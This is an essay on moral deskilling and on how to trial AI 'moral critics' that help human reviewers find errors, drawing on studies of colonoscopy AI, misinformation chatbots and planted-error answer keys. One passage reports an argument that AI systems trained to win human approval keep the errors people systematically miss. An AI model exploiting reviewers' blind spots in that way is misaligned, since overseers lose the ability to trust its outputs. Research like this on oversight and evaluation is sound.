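Philosophers worried about moral deskilling before today's chatbots existed. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and that technology can erode those skills. She holds that people gain moral skill through repeated practice, and that acting well requires close attention to what matters in each situation.

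Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, sets out the argument more fully, using honesty as an example. People first learn to tell the truth by following someone who is already honest. With practice, they learn whom to tell, when and how much. Nobody can be reliably honest without this skill, though a person can have it and fail to use it. If machines take over the tasks that give people practice, the skill weakens or never forms. Vallor was writing about automated weapons, and she thought the danger would remain even if a person supervised the system and could step in.

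A reviewer with a critic is in a similar position. The critic flags that something is missing, and the reviewer confirms it. When the manager looks up a letter that someone else has mentioned, the manager gets practice in using the file but little practice in wondering what Mrs. Dunn wants.

Vallor accepts that technology can also improve moral skills, and that its effect depends on how people use it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish an "authority machine," which tells people what to do, from an "inspiration machine," which prompts them to see something for themselves. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague likes to joke that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She knew he was joking, so she wasn't taking his word for it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue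 that people who understand why something is wrong can apply that understanding to new cases, while people who defer learn only the verdict on one case.

A good critic could train attention in this way, as a teacher does. To answer a question from the critic about what the file records of Mrs. Dunn's own wishes, the manager has to check the file, and may then ask the same question unprompted about the next resident. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research in which professional Go players improved after studying how AI systems play. But a reviewer who learns from a moral critic has no equivalent of a game's result to correct mistakes, and could pick up the critic's blind spots along with its good habits.

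### Unaided performance after AI assistance

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

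The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation, among other things. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that others probably remained and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the fall in the number of growths per patient was not statistically significant, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That objection seems weak, because the number per patient fell by about a fifth, much like the detection rate, and the result narrowly missed significance. However, the number of advanced growths did not fall.

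A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
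| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial doesn't rule out deskilling. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

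Both studies differ greatly from moral review, because a doctor watches for something visible on a screen, while the manager often has to notice that something is missing. Judging whether a news item is genuine is somewhat closer. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who did this over a month. Participants rated each headline and image, discussed it with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and rated it again. They then judged new items alone.

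Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help. On the new items, unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. But the unaided ratings people gave before each discussion did not change significantly over the month. The study is therefore better evidence that people didn't learn than that they lost an ability. All participants used the AI, so waning interest could also explain some of the decline.

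The strongest causal evidence comes from much briefer use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions. In the larger one, randomly chosen participants had access to GPT-5 while they practiced. Everyone then got three more problems to solve alone. Of the 585 people in the final sample, those who had used the AI solved 71% of these problems, and the others solved 77%. The published averages imply that about half of this gap came from people skipping problems, although the difference in skipping was not statistically significant by itself.

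The result probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort rather than forgetting, since adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour and participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers. It also varied with how people used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

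None of these studies tested whether people could find moral errors. Their results make it likely that reviewers with a critic will search less for such errors, but don't show whether reviewers will lose the ability to search for them.

### Coming to share the critic's outlook

Evidence about a shared outlook does come from moral judgments. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, as deontologists do, and the other for the best overall outcome, as utilitarians do.

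In the first study, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one version of the model and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more. Of the 160 people who began, 34 (21%) did not complete all three rounds. The researchers excluded two more, leaving 124.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a better overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both theories reject it. The method gives each person two scores:

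utilitarian score = share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

deontological score = share rejected when the theories conflict ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when the theories agree and four of the ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score of 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.8.

The two groups began with nearly the same scores, but the effects were large for a single session. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, each in the direction of the model's leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

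Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the model's arguments. But the retest used the same dilemmas, so participants may have remembered some of their answers. The first study also lacked a comparison group that worked without AI. A second study, with 274 people, included one and confirmed the immediate shifts, but it had no later retest.

In the second study, participants rated 11 policies, such as mandatory vaccination and tighter gun laws. The rule-based model made participants more deontological, and this shift was associated with less support for nearly all of the policies, regardless of which political side usually favors them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing become wary of endorsing any change. A critic that tends to recommend inaction might make reviewers similarly cautious, though the model in the study never discussed the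 policies with participants.

A critic that mostly reports missing letters would push reviewers toward one view less consistently than a model that argues from one theory 20 times in a row. The risk is greater if the critic also presents value disagreements as errors, because reviewers then see the same weighting week after week. Showing them short statements from both sides should help. Developers could also give two groups of reviewers different critics and compare the groups' verdicts on new value disagreements every few months.

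### Who feels responsible

A reviewer who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to search for errors. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

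People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause it. But they made faster and more accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, where the AI system always left the correct action available.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them. Because a critic leaves the reviewer free to reject its claims, the results for two or more actions are probably the better guide, and they suggest little change. But this applies only if the reviewer is really free to reject them. If the home's owners demanded a written defense every time the manager rejected a critique, the manager might accept every critique and feel that the critic had decided, yet could still take the blame when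 Mrs. Dunn's daughter complained.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewers who must give a verdict before they see the critique should still do some of the searching themselves, but a quick verdict is probably not enough. Rani and colleagues' participants rated every news item before the AI replied, and they still didn't improve. A reviewer should instead list the flaws they found and the documents they checked. The studies of fractions and logic puzzles support this indirectly, since people who kept reasoning for themselves did better later.

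*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a related measure, feedback that helps people notice how they are relying on an AI assistant. When participants who had received this feedback later worked without help, they performed about as well as people who had never used the assistant, but no better. Preventing a loss of skill may therefore be a more realistic aim for reviewers than improving it.

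Another safeguard is to have reviewers handle some cases without a critic. The Polish centers did something similar by switching their AI on or off according to the date. After the first weeks, 47% of the procedures in the study were done without it. If the drop in detection was real, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Cases without a critic may therefore be more useful for measuring skill than for preserving it.

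Developers could also include some critiques they know are wrong, such as one that cites a policy the home doesn't have, to test whether reviewers still check. This might not make reviewers more careful, since useless answers from the AdviceAI chatbot did not stop people from following its next advice. Developers should tell reviewers in advance that some critiques are false, and identify the false ones before reviewers act on any critique.

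Moral exercises give people practice away from live decisions. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried them with 13 company employees, 20 researchers and 15 students, in sessions of 90 minutes to four hours. The participants read about an AI application and individually wrote down their concerns and recommendations. They then took turns reading their recommendations aloud in a circle, without comment, while the others took notes. Each person chose one of the others' recommendations as especially relevant.

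The employees, who discussed a tool their own company was building, rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness. The researchers discussed a fictional university and tended to fall back on stock phrases such as "human in the loop." This suggests using real cases, such as an old file from the care home with an answer for staff to critique. The worksheets, observations and feedback show that people engaged with the exercises, but not that they became better at finding errors.

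### The cost in time and accuracy

These measures take time and could let errors through today to prevent a loss of skill that may never happen. In colonoscopy, switching the AI off to keep doctors in practice could mean missing many precancerous growths. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found such growths in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Similarly, a manager who works without a critic may never find Mrs. Dunn's letter.

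Moral review can avoid most of this problem because few of its decisions have to be made within minutes. The manager can first search the file alone and write down any flaws, then read the critic's report before anyone moves Mrs. Dunn. Tests without a critic can use closed cases whose errors are already on record. Four such cases a week, at 15 minutes each, would take a reviewer an hour. However, a reviewer who has already committed to a verdict may be slower to accept a correct critique.

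If critics became far better than reviewers at every part of the task, there would be less practical reason to keep training reviewers. Vallor would still object, because she thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, in the way that many people value craft skills that machines have made unnecessary. For now, the practical reason is enough to justify the training. Critics miss many omissions and can't establish from a single answer that its reasoning is a rationalization, so reviewers have to catch some errors themselves. They also need enough skill to notice when a critic gets worse.

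The evidence on whether reviewers lose ability is mixed, so it makes sense to start with two measures that take little time. Reviewers can list flaws before reading the critique, and they can review a few closed cases without the critic. If their scores on the closed cases fall, the developer can add more practice.

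## How to test whether a moral critic helps

Testing whether a critic helps requires comparing how many errors reviewers find in moral outputs with and without one. No published experiment appears to have done this. Closed cases can show whether a reviewer's skill is slipping, but not whether the critic helps.

### The nearest experiment

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether a moral critic helps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, they tested how well people find errors in moral reasoning without a critic. They had a model explain step by step whether the conduct in 400 social situations was acceptable, giving it a picture and a short text for each. They checked that the explanations were sound, then planted an error in most of them. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

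| Error in the explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None planted | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The 39.4% figure for omissions is probably too high. Participants answered only yes or no, so some may have guessed or objected to something else. If 15.5% would have said yes to any explanation, only about 28% noticed the omission, since (39.4 − 15.5) ÷ (100 − 15.5) ≈ 0.28. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, so difficulty noticing omissions may depend on the reader's training. Some of Park and colleagues' participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

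Six models judged the same explanations, and all of them found omissions hardest too. They caught 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

Participants also reported errors more often in explanations with hedged wording (50%) than in those with confident wording (40%). A trial of critics should therefore use the same tone for flawed and sound answers.

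### What an answer key can contain

An answer key records which errors an answer really contains. Researchers can create one for moral advice by planting the errors themselves:

- **An omitted fact:** They delete every mention of Mrs. Dunn's letter from a sound answer.
- **A contradicted premise:** They add that she has never minded where she sleeps, which her letter contradicts.
- **A broken inference:** They leave in the argument that nobody can judge her capacity without an assessment, but change the conclusion so that the home moves her before anyone has done one.

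The answer key then comes from the edit, so nobody has to decide whether Mrs. Dunn should move. The researchers still have to check that each error affects the argument.

It takes some work to plant errors that are hard enough to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set was far too easy, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting text such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms or check every planted error by hand, and doesn't know how closely these errors resemble those in real papers.

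Rationalizations require a different kind of answer key. Researchers could take an answer that the price swap has already shown to be a rationalization and score whether the critic or reviewer recommends such a test.

The answer key can't include weightings of values. A researcher could edit the corrected answer to give less weight to Mrs. Dunn's wishes and more to the night nurse, but no record could show that the new weighting is wrong. Reviewers should be able to mark "I would weigh this differently" separately from "this is an error," and the trial should count neither weighting as correct.

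Asking an expert to list the flaws doesn't remove this difficulty, because experts look for different things. According to *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, some Japanese committees that review the ethics of clinical research organize their comments by topic, while others may write little more than "no issues." An expert-written answer key therefore needs several experts.

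Experts can agree about the quality of a critique without agreeing about the position it attacks. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues rated critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory and other fields where nobody has the answers. One position is that an "ought" can be derived from an "is," based on the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. One critique was that the first premise contains an "ought," but that premise only reports a belief. Three raters scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave 0.95 to 1 to a different critique, which pointed out that if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

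Four to six people rated a test set of 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They resolved nearly all of their large disagreements. The three that remained were about what a text meant, how compelling an intuition was, and whether a position had already allowed for the objection. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views of its conclusion.

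Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the collection had grown to 1,461 arguments by August 2026. They estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on it, because human ratings are noisy. One researcher rated nearly all of the arguments, and raters with more varied values might agree less. Still, the method could show whether a critique of the night-nurse answer is accurate and relevant, but not whether her wishes should outweigh the nurse.

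### Making reviewers name the error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is the best template for an expert-made answer key, though it does not cover ethics. Its five datasets contain long answers that experts either confirmed as correct or marked up to show the errors. The subjects are medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban.

The errors in the medical answers are genuine mistakes by language models. Experts wrote the flawed science answers, and models planted the mathematical errors for people to check. A moral trial could also mix natural and planted errors to see whether reviewers who find one kind also find the other.

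Recchia and colleagues scored models on whether they recognized that an answer was flawed and whether they identified the same error as the expert. The best model identified the error in 80% of the flawed medical answers, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. Models and humans both did worse on arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the error in 40% of these and the human experts did so in 26%, although the experts often disagreed about what the error was.

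A trial of a moral critic should also require reviewers to name the error. Otherwise, someone who rejected the advice about Mrs. Dunn because it sounded too brisk would get credit for finding the error involving her letter.

Even in medicine, the experts found only 222 of the 319 items clear enough to mark as reliable. The share would probably be lower for a set of moral cases.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

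An answer key can miss the same errors as the people it is used to test. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI safety research. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people misjudge them in systematic ways. If developers train AI systems to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people tend to miss. Human reviewers can also share biases with one another, as AI systems do.

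The paper offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but its concern applies to moral advice. If the experts, the reviewers and the critic all overlooked the future roommate's privacy, the answer key wouldn't list it, and everyone could get a perfect score despite missing it.

Planting errors solves part of this problem, because the researchers know what they deleted even if nobody else notices. But they can delete only what they have thought of. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones left in an assistant trained on human ratings. A trial with only planted errors may therefore make both reviewers and critics look better than they are.

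Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can check but other people can't. For the care-home case, a specialist in the law on mental capacity could write the answer key, and ordinary managers could be the reviewers. This would work for the claim that the home may decide for Mrs. Dunn, but less well for the question of how much her roommate's privacy matters, which no profession has settled.

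### A trial step by step

These pieces could form a trial like this:

1. Researchers collect closed cases, each with a file, a question and a sound answer. A panel of people with different moral views removes any answer whose soundness they dispute.
2. The researchers copy each answer and plant one error in the copy, much as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes.
3. The critic writes a critique of every answer. The researchers save these critiques so that every reviewer of an answer sees the same one, and experts mark each claim as true or false.
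4. The researchers randomly assign reviewers to conditions. No reviewer sees both versions of a case.
5. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the answer, names any error and marks any value disagreement separately.
6. Scorers who don't know the reviewer's condition compare the named errors with the key. A panel judges any that match nothing in it, since a sound answer may contain a real error that nobody planted.

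The trial needs four conditions.

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone, with the same amount of time | How many errors people find without help |
| Critic alone | Whether the critic finds errors that reviewers miss |
| Reviewers with the critic | Whether the two together do better than either alone |
| Reviewers with a critic that is sometimes wrong | Whether reviewers check its claims |

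The critic-alone condition is easy to run because it needs no reviewers, and it could save developers from running the other conditions. Based on debate experiments with code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, and that the judge verifies the critique instead of taking the critic's word for it.

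For the critic that is sometimes wrong, the researchers could alter a random quarter of the critiques, adding a false claim to some and removing a true claim from others. An ordinary critic also makes mistakes, but the researchers can't choose where. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) shows that an AI system's mistakes can make people less accurate than they would be without its help. When the system misjudged a defect in a video game, testers who had its help were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for testers working without it.

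Reviewers may also notice a mistake and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The trial should therefore record a reviewer's opinion of the critique separately from their verdict on the answer.

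Three scores matter most:

- **Errors caught:** the share of flawed answers in which the reviewer names the planted error.
- **Sound answers wrongly rejected:** the share of sound answers that the reviewer rejects because of an error that isn't there.
- **Errors caught when the critic is silent:** the share of planted errors that the reviewer names when the critique doesn't mention them.

Half of the answers in this trial contain a planted error. Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, so a smaller share of the critic's flags will be correct there than in the trial.

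### Locking the first review

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar planned study of scientific peer review. Fifty students from one laboratory will each review four of ten manuscripts. After a student submits a first review that nobody can change, the researchers will randomly assign the student either to read saved AI feedback or to keep working alone for the same amount of time. Both groups will then submit a final review.

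The main outcome is the share of expert-confirmed major problems that each student finds. The researchers will also count serious criticisms that are wrong, and cases where a student correctly identifies a problem but later drops or weakens it without good reason. A moral trial should also use this last measure, because a final score alone can't show whether a critic led a reviewer to drop a correct objection.

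The study is still a plan. Yao and colleagues describe it as preregistered, but they have to settle several of its rules before registering it. They have no ethics approval and have not begun recruiting.

Its design also can't show whether people search less when they know help is coming, which a moral trial needs to measure. Students don't learn whether they will receive AI feedback until they have submitted the first review, but a care-home manager who uses a critic every week knows to expect its help. Reviewers in the moral trial should therefore know from the start that they have a critic, and see its critique beside the answer. A fifth group could submit a first review before seeing the critique, to test whether doing so keeps people searching.

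### How many errors the pair would catch

The benefit of a critic depends on three rates. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 40% of errors, the critic flags 60% of those the reviewer misses, and the reviewer accepts 70% of these true flags. Assuming that reviewers keep the errors they found themselves, the share that the pair catches is:

reviewer's own rate + (share the reviewer misses × critic's rate × acceptance rate)

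0.40 + (0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70) = 65%

Now suppose the reviewer relies on the critic and searches less, so that the reviewer's own rate falls to 20%:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70) = 54%

The reviewer and critic together still catch more errors than the reviewer did alone. But the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors that the critic doesn't flag, half as many as before. If the critic also flags 60% of the errors that reviewers find on their own, it flags 60% of all errors, more than the pair catches. Accepting every flag would therefore catch more errors, but it would also reject every sound answer that the critic wrongly flagged.

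These calculations assume that the critic is equally likely to flag any error the reviewer misses. In practice, errors that reviewers miss may also be harder for the critic to catch. The table shows three critics that each flag 60 of 100 errors overall. Reviewers alone find 40 of the 100, and reviewers who rely on the critic still find 20 of those 40.

| Critic's rate on the 40 errors reviewers find alone | Critic's rate on the 60 they miss | Errors caught if reviewers keep searching | Errors caught if they search less |
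|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 74 | 58 |
| 60% | 60% | 65 | 54 |
| 90% | 40% | 57 | 49 |

All three critics would score the same in the critic-alone condition, but a reviewer who keeps searching while using one of them would catch between 57 and 74 errors, depending on the critic. In an extreme case, a critic could flag all 40 errors that reviewers find on their own and no others. Reviewers who relied on it would catch 34 errors, fewer than the 40 they would catch without it.

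Park and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary critic would be closer to the bottom row, since people and models were both weakest on omissions. Litvak found that different systems missed different errors, which is more encouraging because developers may be able to choose a critic that finds more of what reviewers miss.

The assumption also affects how to score cases where the critic is silent. The critic in the bottom row misses 4 of the 40 errors that reviewers find alone and 36 of the other 60, so it is silent on 40 errors in total. Reviewers without a critic would find only 4 of these, or 10%, because most are difficult. If reviewers with the critic found 5%, the fair comparison would be with that 10%. Comparing it with the overall unaided rate of 40% would greatly exaggerate the harm from relying on the critic. Removing true claims from critiques at random also helps, because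 it makes the critic silent about some of the easier errors.

A modest trial could detect a large drop in searching. By the usual statistical standards, telling 40% from 20% on the silent cases takes about 80 judgments of flawed answers in each group. Telling 65% from 54%, the difference that a locked first review might make to the total, takes about 300 per group. Both figures are for independent judgments, so a trial in which each reviewer judges several answers would need more.
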